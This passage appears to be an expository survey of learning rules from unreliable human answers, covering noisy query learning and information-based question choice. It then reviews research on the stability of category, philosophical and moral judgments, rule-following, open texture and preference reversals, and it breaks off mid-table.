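Angluin and colleagues therefore also studied *malicious membership queries*, in which an adversary decides which inputs get a wrong answer, so the errors can fall in the worst possible places. The errors are persistent, and the limit L applies to them as it did to abstentions.

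Their general method works for kinds of rule that can be adjusted to fit a few exceptions. A decision tree, for example, can treat any single input as a special case by adding a branch. The learner records the answers while running an ordinary algorithm that assumes they are all right. From time to time the algorithm submits a whole rule and gets a counterexample. If the counterexample contradicts a recorded answer, that answer was wrong, so the learner keeps the counterexample, discards everything else and starts again. Each restart exposes another wrong answer, so the algorithm runs at most L + 1 times.

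As with abstentions, this relies on the replies about whole rules being right, so the person would have to notice their own mistakes.

A learner that can cope with wrong answers can also cope with abstentions, by replacing each "I don't know" with an arbitrary "yes" or "no" and treating it as a possible error. In 1997, Angluin and colleagues left open whether every kind of rule that a learner can find in polynomial time despite abstentions can also be found in polynomial time despite errors.

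Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury (2004), in *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, settled this for kinds of rule that are *closed under projection*, meaning that fixing the value of a feature always leaves a rule of the same kind. If a learner can find such rules in polynomial time with correct answers, it can also do so with either abstentions or malicious errors. The converse holds for these rules too, because a learner that works with abstentions also works when there are none. Their algorithm also tolerates errors in the replies about whole rules. They write that this solves the problems from 1997, although the theorem doesn't cover rules without the projection property.

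Errors can still require far more questions than abstentions. Angluin and colleagues' method for monotone DNF rules needs at most 160 membership queries when there are 20 features, three alternatives in the rule and five abstentions. If those five answers are errors instead, the bound is around 41,000, ignoring constants.

They also constructed a case in which the gap is unavoidable. Under the rule, the correct answer is "yes" for four of 20 items and for one code item that belongs to that set of four. If the person abstains on five of the 20, at most 32 rules remain, and the learner can submit them one after another. If the person instead says "no" to everything, only five answers are false, but the learner can't tell which of the 4,845 possible sets of four is the right one. Each rule it submits may get a counterexample that eliminates only that rule, so it may need 4,844 questions.

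### What a doubtful answer is worth

If the errors are random, the learner can calculate how much it should expect to find out from an answer:

information = H(answer) − H(answer given the hypothesis)

H is *entropy*, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is how unpredictable the person's reply is to the learner. The second is how unpredictable the reply would still be if the learner knew which hypothesis was right. This remaining unpredictability comes from the person's own mistakes.

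For a question that splits the hypotheses evenly, the first term is 1. If the person is wrong with probability p, the second is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The answer therefore provides 1 − H(p) bits of information. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses takes 10 bits, so the smallest number of independent answers that could be enough is roughly 10 / (1 − H(p)). *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) explains that a binary search with random errors is equivalent to sending a message over a line that flips some of its bits, when the sender can see what arrives.

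*Noisy (Binary) Searching*, by Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, gives a method for finding a threshold that gets fairly close to this minimum. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of n positions, the method needs on average at most (log₂ n + log₂ (1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(p)) answers to find it with a failure probability of at most δ. The last column of the table uses this formula with δ = 0.05.

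| Error rate | Bits per answer | Minimum for 1,024 hypotheses | Enough on average to find a threshold with 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | about 19 | 33 |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 84 | 146 |
| 45% | 0.007 | about 1,400 | 2,400 |

Taking a majority vote on each question is less efficient. If 30% of answers are wrong, a learner has to ask each question 39 times, or 390 times in all, to get all ten steps of an ordinary binary search right with 95% reliability.

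Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* avoids these votes by giving each hypothesis a weight and never eliminating any. After each answer, the learner multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 1 − β if the hypothesis agrees with the answer and by β if it doesn't, where β is less than one half. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and asks the question that splits the total weight most evenly.

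In the tank photograph example with β = 0.2, a mistaken "no" to the tank under cloud no longer rules out "tank" and "vehicle". It lowers them from 25% to 10% each and raises the two hypotheses about light to 40% each. If the person then says "yes" to two more pictures of tanks under cloud, "tank" and "vehicle" rise to 40% each and the hypotheses about light fall to 10% each.

The search can stall when one hypothesis has most of the weight, because the learner can then predict nearly every answer. To avoid this, Nowak looks for two questions to which only this hypothesis gives different answers, and picks one at random. With this change, the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of questions for many kinds of rule, including flat boundaries. In general, repeating every question takes more questions in total, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of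 the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) uses similar weights to learn a flat boundary from invented inputs. It breaks the problem into two-dimensional searches. The first finds the right balance between two features and merges them into one, the next balances the merged feature against a third, and so on. In each search, the learner keeps a probability for every direction on a circle and asks a question that splits the directions into two groups of equal total probability. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, the learner multiplies the probabilities in the group that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − p) and those in the other group by 2p. The number of questions is within a constant factor of the best possible.

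For a digit image with 784 pixels, this still takes 783 searches, and each has to be very precise because their errors add up. Under the bound that Chen and colleagues prove, a final accuracy of 0.01 takes 21 questions per search, or about 16,400 in total, even if every answer is right. They also assume the same error rate for every question, although each search moves toward the boundary, where people are least reliable. This matters less for the applications they have in mind, automated experiments and probing somebody else's classifier to evade it, because no person has to judge the inputs.

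### An easy question can beat an even split

Once the error rate varies from one question to another, an even split is no longer always worth most. Suppose the learner can ask one of two questions. The first splits the hypotheses 50 to 50, but people get it wrong 40% of the time. It yields 1 − H(0.4), or 0.03 bits. The second splits them 90 to 10, and people get it wrong only 2% of the time. The learner expects a "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884, so the question yields

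H(0.884) − H(0.02) = 0.52 − 0.14 = 0.38 bits

The clear question is worth about thirteen times as much. The even split would be better only if people got it wrong less than about 16% of the time. Dasgupta's rule from the beginning would choose the even split regardless, because it depends only on the hypotheses. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* confirms that even splitting, which is nearly optimal when all answers are right, can perform very poorly when some are wrong. It offers another rule with a proven guarantee, which also works when some questions take more resources than others and their errors are correlated.

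The learner can't rely on easy questions alone. Even a perfect answer to the second question would yield only 0.47 bits, and afterwards only hard questions may be left to separate the remaining hypotheses. The learner might then search for an easier question that separates the same hypotheses.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show why a robot can often ask an easier question and learn just as much. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. If it shows the person movements at 4.9 and 5.1 m/s and asks which is better, the answer should divide the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. Movements at 2 and 8 m/s would also divide the range at 5, assuming that people prefer whichever is closer to their ideal speed, and only people whose ideal is near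 5 would find the choice hard.

The standard method at the time, *volume removal*, chose the question whose answer was expected to rule out the most remaining possibilities. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under this method. The robot can't predict which of two identical movements the person will pick, and the method doesn't distinguish that from uncertainty about what the person wants. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at one with a lower score.

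They used the information formula instead, which gives a pair of identical movements a score of zero. To calculate the second term, the robot needs a model of how people choose. In their model, the chance that a person picks a movement is proportional to exp(R), where R is how much the person values it. If two movements have the same value, the person picks each half the time. If their values differ by 3, the person picks the better one 95% of the time.

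Fifteen people tried the two methods on a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve on a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the questions chosen by the information formula easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the easier questions. This preference matters most, because a question can be easy without being useful. But the groups were small, and the participants had first ranked the relevant features in plain language to make their answers more consistent, so they had thought about what they wanted before the questions began.

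Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot subtract a penalty from the value of each question, for example for the time it takes to answer. They proved that the robot should stop asking when even its best question has a penalty greater than its value. At an error rate of 45%, it may reach that point very soon.

Their model treats a question as hard only if the person values both options about equally. But someone may care a lot whether a cup passes one centimetre or three from a laptop, and still be unable to tell the two apart in a small video. The robot would predict a confident, correct answer. A learner could instead estimate difficulty from people's earlier replies, as one network did after it was trained on people's answers about ambiguous digits. This requires many answers to similar questions, and a learner that has just invented a new kind of input won't have them.

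### When the error model is wrong

A learner that underestimates how often people are wrong stops asking too soon. Suppose two hypotheses remain, and the learner asks questions that separate them until one has a probability of at least 95%. If it assumes an error rate of 10%, it will stop as soon as one hypothesis is two answers ahead, which it will calculate as a probability of nearly 99%. If people are in fact wrong 40% of the time, it will stop after about four answers on average and choose the wrong hypothesis 31% of the time. With the right error rate, it would continue until one hypothesis was eight answers ahead, which would take about 37 answers on average, and it would choose the wrong one 4% of the time.

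Overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it, because Nowak's guarantee holds only as long as the assumed error rate β is greater than the true error rate on every question. Setting β too high only makes the learner slower.

A learner can easily set β too low for the questions that matter most. As *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* points out, work on noisy search has typically assumed the same chance of a wrong answer wherever the learner asks. But someone who labels clear photographs almost perfectly may be close to guessing on the borderline ones, which are the ones a learner selects when it seeks an even split. If the learner measured the error rate on clear photographs, it would give far too much weight to the borderline answers.

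If people are usually wrong about a question, no value of β below one half is high enough. A learner that assumes people are right more often than not will become surer of the wrong hypothesis as it gets more answers. For example, most people would call the plywood cut-out a tank. If the learner knows that 95% of them would, it can reverse their answers and learn as much as it would from answers that are right 95% of the time.

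The learner can't detect these errors by checking whether people agree. If two people are each independently wrong with probability p, they will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a learner can estimate p from how often people disagree. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment with disputed photographs, two people chose the same label 81.3% of the time, which would fit an error rate of about 10%. But people would nearly always agree about the cut-out, so the same calculation would give an error rate of about 5% when the true rate is 95%. Asking more people about the same photograph wouldn't help, because the learner would have to show them the back of the cut-out.

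## How stable are people's judgments about unfamiliar and far-fetched cases?

Someone who judged the plywood cut-out to be a tank in May will probably judge it the same way in June. But people often change their answers even when nothing about the case has changed, and such answers are a poor guide to what they meant. Psychologists have tested this with everyday categories since the 1970s. Philosophers became interested when experiments suggested that readers' verdicts on a thought experiment depended on what they had read just before it.

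### Are bookends furniture?

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category. Four weeks later, the students answered all the questions again. A separate group rated how typical each item was of its category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them between sessions.

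*Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) reports that people in one test repeated 88% of their answers overall. It also describes a similar test on 60 students, with a gap of three to four weeks. Those students repeated 90% of their answers overall, but only about 82% for borderline items, those in the middle of the typicality scale.

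This is what would happen if everyone had a settled view of each borderline item but slipped at random one time in ten, since a person's two answers would then differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). As with the doubtful digits, people disagree with each other more often than they change their own answers. For the most disputed items, about 35% of students gave the minority answer, so two students picked at random would disagree about 45% of the time.

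These items are ordinary. Hampton and colleagues mention rugs, paintings and televisions, all of which the students had presumably seen many times.

*The construction of categorization judgments* (Koriat and Sorka, 2015) proposes that people work out such answers on the spot. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit may compare it with an apple, then think of a green prune, then remember that nobody puts olives in a fruit salad. In their model, a person thinks of at most seven considerations, stops early if three in a row agree, and goes with the majority. A week later, other considerations may come to mind, so the answer may change.

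Suppose that 95% of the considerations that could occur to someone favour "yes", and ignore early stopping. A majority of seven will then almost always favour "yes" too. If 70% favour "yes", the majority will do so 87% of the time, and the person's answers on two occasions will differ 22% of the time. At 55%, the answers will differ 48% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses.

The setting also affects what comes to mind. Koriat and Sorka had 36 students read a short story before each of ten such questions. Students gave the unusual answer 42% of the time after stories that suited the usual answer, and 64% of the time after stories that suggested the opposite. The majority answer reversed for three questions: whether dancing is a sport, whether fishing is a sport, and whether architecture is a science.

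Hampton and colleagues tested whether people waver because nobody has told them what the classification is for. They gave some students a purpose, such as writing tax rules or organising a department store's stock list. Overall, students repeated about 90% of their answers with or without a purpose. Having a purpose did change a few answers. Students who were thinking of a department store were less inclined to count electrical appliances as furniture, probably because shops sell them in another department.

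Another possible remedy is to let people say "I don't know". Hampton, Aina and colleagues, in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, found that this option made people's answers more consistent over time when the questions were about facts, but not when they were about concepts. It is apparently easier for people to notice that they never learned a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, than to notice that their opinion about bookends will change within a month. So a learner can't rely on people to abstain when their answers are unstable.

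### Changing the order of thought experiments

The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented the Truetemp case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. In one version, a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that he is always right about the temperature around him, but he has no idea that this has happened. One day he believes that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Reliabilism implies that he knows the temperature, but Lehrer thought that he doesn't.

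Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, varied what students read before this case. Students who read it first rated the claim that the man knows the temperature 2.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemistry professor who knows from a journal that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas, and 3.2 among those who had just read about a gambler with a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads. They concluded that such judgments can't serve as evidence for or against a theory of knowledge.

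Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, found a similar shift. After reading about the gambler, 55% of her participants said that the man knows the temperature, compared with 40% after a clear case of knowledge. But order did not shift verdicts on the clear cases in this way, and people were less confident about the cases where verdicts shifted. Wright argued that people can therefore tell which of their intuitions are stable.

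*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to reproduce the Truetemp effect found by Swain and colleagues, followed by three larger experiments. In the first, with 1,626 participants, the average rating was between 3.4 and 3.7 whatever they had read beforehand. The second used a yes-or-no question, and 57% attributed knowledge in the Truetemp case after reading about the gambler, compared with 39% of those who read the Truetemp case alone. The third used a version much closer to Lehrer's original wording and found no significant difference. Either the second result was due to chance or the effect depends on small details of the experiment.

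This weakens the sceptics' case, but it also removes some of Wright's evidence. If verdicts on the Truetemp case don't really shift, low confidence in them can't have predicted that they would.

Order effects on judgments about moral dilemmas are more robust. The usual examples are two versions of the trolley problem, which is similar to the case Reddy and colleagues used to show why a learner might invent a query. In both versions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that people were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read about the footbridge first. The order mainly changed their judgments about the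 switch. The effects were about as large for professional philosophers as for everyone else.

The order of the cases also affected whether the philosophers afterwards accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect.

Most earlier experiments had used people without philosophical training. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the "expertise defense" of thought experiments, which holds that such results tell us little about trained philosophers. To give this defence its best chance, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They told half the participants to consider variants of each case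 and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

Some of the questions tested wording as well as order. In one, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants chose between the same options described as 600 people dying for certain and a three-in-four chance of everyone dying. People usually prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

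Wording and order substantially affected the philosophers' judgments. The effects were no smaller among people who had been made to reflect, knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on these issues, or reported having had a stable opinion beforehand.

Experiments like these compare the averages of different groups, so they don't show how many people would change their answers. If 60% approve of an act described in one wording and 50% approve in another, the wording might affect only 10% of people. It could also affect as many as 90%, if 50% approve only in the first wording and 40% only in the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raised this objection to the earlier research in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They gave the same people more than one wording and concluded that the results strengthened the case that moral judgments are unreliable.

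People also change their verdicts when neither the wording nor the order is meant to sway them. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), participants rated whether someone should act in a series of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed at least slightly, but only 14% of the verdicts changed (for example, from "should act" to something else). The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. The researchers tested three possible explanations for the changes and found no evidence for any of them.

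The 14% is between the overall rate for everyday categories and the rate for borderline items, though the comparison is rough because the answer scales and the gaps between sessions were different. If these changes are random slips, each verdict has about an 8% chance of being wrong. By the formula for doubtful answers, a verdict on a question that splits the hypotheses evenly would still provide about 0.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect answer. A learner that gives its hypotheses weights could handle random errors at that rate. Always asking about the footbridge first would be a bigger problem, because the resulting errors would all go the same way. The learner could detect this problem by shuffling the order for different people.

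### Do unusual cases make judgment unreliable?

Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, argues that instability is built into the way philosophers use cases. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Philosophers invent cases to choose between theories. The theories agree about everyday cases, so philosophers need cases on which they disagree.
2. Such cases are unusual, and they separate things that normally go together. Pushing someone off the footbridge is an act of violence that does more good than harm. The stories also tend to contain vivid details that have nothing to do with the question.
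3. People judge everyday cases well partly because these things do go together. When they come apart, people can no longer rely on the abilities that normally serve them well.
4. In experiments, verdicts on such cases vary with irrelevant factors, such as the reader's gender and the order of presentation.
5. So the verdicts are unreliable, and philosophers shouldn't use them to choose between theories.

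The first step also fairly describes a disambiguation query, with theories in place of hypotheses. *Book Review* (LSE Review of Books, 2017) calls the result a tension in the method, because the same features that let a case distinguish between theories make verdicts about it unreliable. If this holds in general, a learner's most informative questions will tend to be the ones people are worst at answering.

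Machery doesn't distrust human judgment as a whole. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Cappelen asks what is wrong with verdicts on cases if they are just ordinary judgments and ordinary judgments are mostly fine. Machery answers by pointing to the unusual features in the second step. His argument therefore needs those features to be what makes people unreliable, and evidence that verdicts sometimes vary isn't enough to establish this.

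Even that evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2008. Knobe (2021) reviews the research and argues that intuitions are surprisingly stable across both groups of people and situations. Other researchers looked for some of the best-known differences between cultures and didn't find them. When a large project repeated 40 experiments from this field, about three-quarters of the findings held up, so the experiments aren't generally worthless. But the Truetemp effect is at best fragile, and order effects on trolley cases don't by themselves show that every thought experiment is unreliable.

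Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that framing effects exist but argues that they change too few verdicts to make moral intuitions unreliable in general. Whether intuitions are reliable enough depends on how much reliability one needs. An intuition that stays the same under four out of five changes of wording is decent evidence, but it would be rash to overturn a theory on the basis of one alone.

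A case can separate things that normally go together, such as knowledge and true belief held for good reasons, without being far-fetched. Suppose someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief about the time is true and they have a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say that it isn't knowledge.

The best argument for strange cases is that they can isolate a single factor. Someone who objects to pushing a person off the footbridge but not to flipping the switch might object to touching the victim, or to using the victim's death as a means. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment included a third version, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. This is even less likely to happen than the push, but it removes the physical contact and still uses the death as a means. Comparing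 all three versions therefore shows which factor matters to someone. Earlier research had found that both factors matter.

Machery could reply that separating the factors is what disrupts people's judgment. People respond to each factor separately, which is some evidence against this because it suggests they can still tell the cases apart. But it doesn't show that their verdicts are right.

In a 2011 discussion of how outlandish imaginary cases may be, Jakob Elster considers the objection that moral principles are meant to guide action in the actual world, so it may not matter what they imply in a world with ray guns. This objection resembles the argument that it doesn't matter how an envelope sorter classifies noise. It has the same weakness, since people may want a principle to cover situations that haven't come up yet. In *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood (2017) defend short, wholly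 invented scenarios and argue that the usual complaints are about examples that philosophers have used badly, fanciful or not.

### Signs that an answer will change

Koriat and Sorka's main experiment is the best evidence on whether confidence predicts stability. They asked 33 students the same 100 category questions seven times, in two sessions a week apart. The students repeated their first answer 89% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 90 for items they always answered the same way and 72 for the rest.

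Students were more confident at first in the answers that proved more stable. Their confidence averaged 86 for first answers they later repeated at least three times out of six, and 62 for those they repeated less often. They also gave the more stable answers faster, in about 4 seconds instead of 6. A learning system could therefore use response times as some warning that an answer is unstable, without asking people how sure they are.

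Confidence gives only limited warning that an answer will change, though. The correlation between a student's confidence in a first answer and how often they repeated it averaged only 0.37, and even answers given with complete confidence sometimes changed. Confidence also depended on context. After a story that suggested the unusual answer, students who gave that answer were more confident (83) than those who gave the usual one (72). They had no way of knowing that a different story would have led them to a different answer. This may be why the philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less susceptible to order effects.

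Confidence also doesn't guard against errors that most people share. Koriat and Sorka describe earlier studies of general-knowledge questions that most people get wrong, where those who gave the popular wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who were right. The plywood tank would probably have the same effect.

Answers are also less stable for cases close to a boundary, and disagreement between people is a good sign that a case is close to one. In Koriat and Sorka's experiment, the items that divided the students were largely the same ones on which individual students wavered (the correlation was 0.81). A learning system could therefore ask several people a question once each, instead of asking one person again a month later. If they disagree, any one of them would probably give unstable answers too.

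The evidence that strangeness alone makes judgments unstable is much weaker. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas about sacrificing people with the items on two standard moral questionnaires. Judgments about the dilemmas were about as stable as judgments about the questionnaire items on all three of Rehren's measures. If far-fetched cases made people waver, judgments about the dilemmas should have been less stable.

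An item can look like a borderline case just because people don't know what it is. Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that how typical an item seemed usually predicted how many people would put it in the category. Some of the exceptions arose because unfamiliarity with the items affected their typicality ratings. In Koriat and Sorka's first experiment, 11 of the 21 students didn't know what a lamprey was when they had to decide whether it was a fish. They needed a description or a picture, and their trouble with the word is little evidence of how sharply they distinguish fish from other animals.

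None of these studies made a case stranger while keeping it equally far from the category boundary. A proper test would do this, and it would be easy to run. Researchers could ask people whether a vehicle counts as a tank, using a clear tank and a borderline armoured car, each in a field and on the moon, and repeat the questions a month later. Putting the clear tank on the moon would probably make little difference to how often people changed their minds about it.

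Machery's argument may therefore be less of a problem for a learner than it first appears. A query has to be a case on which the learner's hypotheses disagree, but that case can be far from borderline for the person answering. For example, the tank under cloud split the four hypotheses evenly, but anyone who meant tanks would have answered without hesitation.

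## Is there a fact about what the person meant in an edge case?

Suppose a park keeper put up a sign reading "No vehicles in the park" before anyone had heard of electric scooters. Years later, a learning system that has to apply the rule asks the keeper whether it covers scooters. The keeper knows what a scooter is and can easily answer. But the question is about what the keeper meant by the sign, and the keeper may never have meant anything definite about scooters.

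In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Similarly, the keeper may have had an answer before being asked, or may create one by replying. A fourth umpire might think some pitches are neither balls nor strikes, whatever anyone calls them. Some philosophers think words like "vehicle" leave gaps of this kind.

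### What someone meant by "plus"

The simplest view is that the keeper had an answer without ever having thought about it. Someone who has never added 68 and 57 still seems to mean something by "plus" that makes 125 the right answer. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned even this in a 1982 book about Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example. A person has never added a number as large as 57, and a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus":

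x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose every sum a person has ever done fits two rules, addition and another rule that gives 5 for 68 + 57 instead of 125. A learner would ask the person which rule they meant. Kripke's sceptic asks which fact makes it true that the person meant addition, and he allows any fact about the person's behaviour or thoughts, even granting them a perfect memory. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's version for ordinary words. Someone who learned the word "table" without thinking about the Eiffel Tower, as nearly everyone does, might have meant "tabair", which covers chairs at the base of the tower and tables everywhere else.

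The *dispositional* reply is that the person meant plus because they would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. A learner relies on something like this when it treats a new answer as evidence of what someone meant all along. Kripke's sceptic has three objections:

- People can only ever answer a finite number of questions. All the answers someone could give in a lifetime also fit a rule that switches to 5 for numbers too large for them to add.
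- Nobody could be consistently wrong. Someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6 is presumably adding badly, but on this view they are correctly following some other rule. By the same reasoning, the plywood cut-out would be a tank for anyone who would call it one.
- A disposition shows what someone would answer, and meaning is supposed to determine what they ought to answer.

A defender can say that only answers given under ideal conditions count. For enormous sums, those conditions would include a much bigger brain, and nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say. If the defender adds that this person would carry out their intention to add, the defender is assuming what was supposed to be explained. For the keeper, ideal conditions might just mean having watched some scooters and had time to think. A learner could arrange that, but somebody has to choose what the keeper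 watches. A keeper who has seen a scooter nearly hit a toddler may answer differently from one who has seen a scooter carry someone who can't walk far.

In a more recent reply, which Verheggen summarises, James Shaw argues that people mean addition because it is the most regular way to continue the sums they have done. This works quite well against "quus", which departs from addition at 57 for no reason. It doesn't help with scooters, because a ban that covers them is no less regular than one that doesn't.

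In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about the individual and appeals to the community instead. People are entitled to say that someone means plus if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, much as a customer can assume that a grocer who hands over five red apples understands "five". Simon Blackburn objected that a community also gives only finitely many answers, so all its members might be following the rule that switches to 5. The solution also doesn't help with scooters if people disagree about whether a scooter is a vehicle, because then there is no common practice to compare the keeper's answer with.

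Verheggen notes that the sceptic's problem remains unresolved after forty years. This mostly doesn't matter for a learning system, because the sceptic's doubts apply to cars as much as to scooters and so can't explain why scooters are harder. People promptly answer 125 when asked to add 68 and 57, and will give the same answer next month. Edge cases are difficult because people hesitate or disagree over them, and that needs a different explanation.

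### Cases that no definition foresaw

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts people apply to the world have *open texture*. However carefully people define a word, they may meet a case that neither the definition nor their past use of the word settles. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a cat next door that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It is unclear whether such an animal would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

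Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know in advance where the next doubt will come from. "Mother" used to be fairly clear, since the woman who produced the egg was also the one who carried the child. Once medicine allowed these to be two different women, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often appears when features that speakers assumed would go together occur separately.

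Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold. They think people use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, so scientists can discover whether a strange new metal is gold. If that is right, a learner with a question about gold should ask a chemist. But scientists can't discover in a laboratory whether a scooter is a vehicle. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that classification depends on its purpose. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with vegetables such as lettuce, while a biologist groups them with fruits such as oranges.

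*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Someone who isn't sure what animal is in the next room lacks information, and a closer look may help. But if they have examined a gigantic creature thoroughly and still don't know whether to call it a cat, their question is about the meaning of "cat".

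The ban on vehicles in the park comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart (1958) argued in *Separation of Law and Morals* that a general word needs a *core* of standard cases that nobody doubts, such as cars. Around it is a *penumbra* of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart explained why asking about the purpose of a rule may not settle these cases. The people who banned vehicles decided that quiet in the park was worth more than letting cars in. They hadn't thought of a child in an electric toy car, so they never decided whether quiet was worth more than that child's pleasure, and their aim was as incomplete as their definition of a vehicle.

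Hart also described how a judge can hide this gap. The judge picks some features of a standard vehicle, for example that it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and treats anything with those features as a vehicle. This rule bans the toy car and permits the bicycle, regardless of what anyone wanted. An electric scooter has all three features, so a system that had learned this rule from examples of cars and buses would confidently ban it.

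Even in core cases, what a rule covers may depend on its purpose. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the example of a truck in perfect working order that people want to use as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without considering the ban's purpose. A learner should therefore ask the keeper "Does your ban cover this?" rather than "Is this a vehicle?", because the answers may differ.

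### Bets at the Four Queens

The last umpire's view has its best support in research on preferences. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, win 12 chips | 1/12, lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
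| Long shot | 2/12, win 79 chips | 10/12, lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

People first chose which of two bets they would rather play, a safer one or a long shot. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each. About half chose the safer bet, but 87% of those people asked a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. If these people acted on all their answers, a dealer could sell one of them the long shot for 10 chips, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for 8, leaving that person 2 chips poorer without having played either bet.

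Slovic explains that people look mainly at the chances when they choose, but when they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner, which are harder to compare directly with a price.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this research. They tested 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have finally found out what they had wanted all along, or the penalties may have trained them to give consistent answers.

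Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Simon et al. (2008) repeat a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. Koriat and Sorka give a similar account of category judgments, in which the students they tested also seemed to work out answers from whatever came to mind.

The bets are a favourable case for this view because their average results are equal, which leaves little reason to prefer either, though reversals also occurred when the averages differed. Few people would need to construct a preference between winning and losing 12 chips. The keeper probably doesn't need to construct an answer about buses either, but may well construct one about scooters.

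### A confident "yes", a hesitant "yes" and a refusal

The same reply from the keeper can mean different things, depending on which of the three views is right.

| The keeper... | If the keeper already had an answer | If nothing settled the case | If the question produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| confidently says "yes" | Good evidence that the ban always covered scooters | A new decision that came easily | A result of this wording and this moment, which another wording might reverse |
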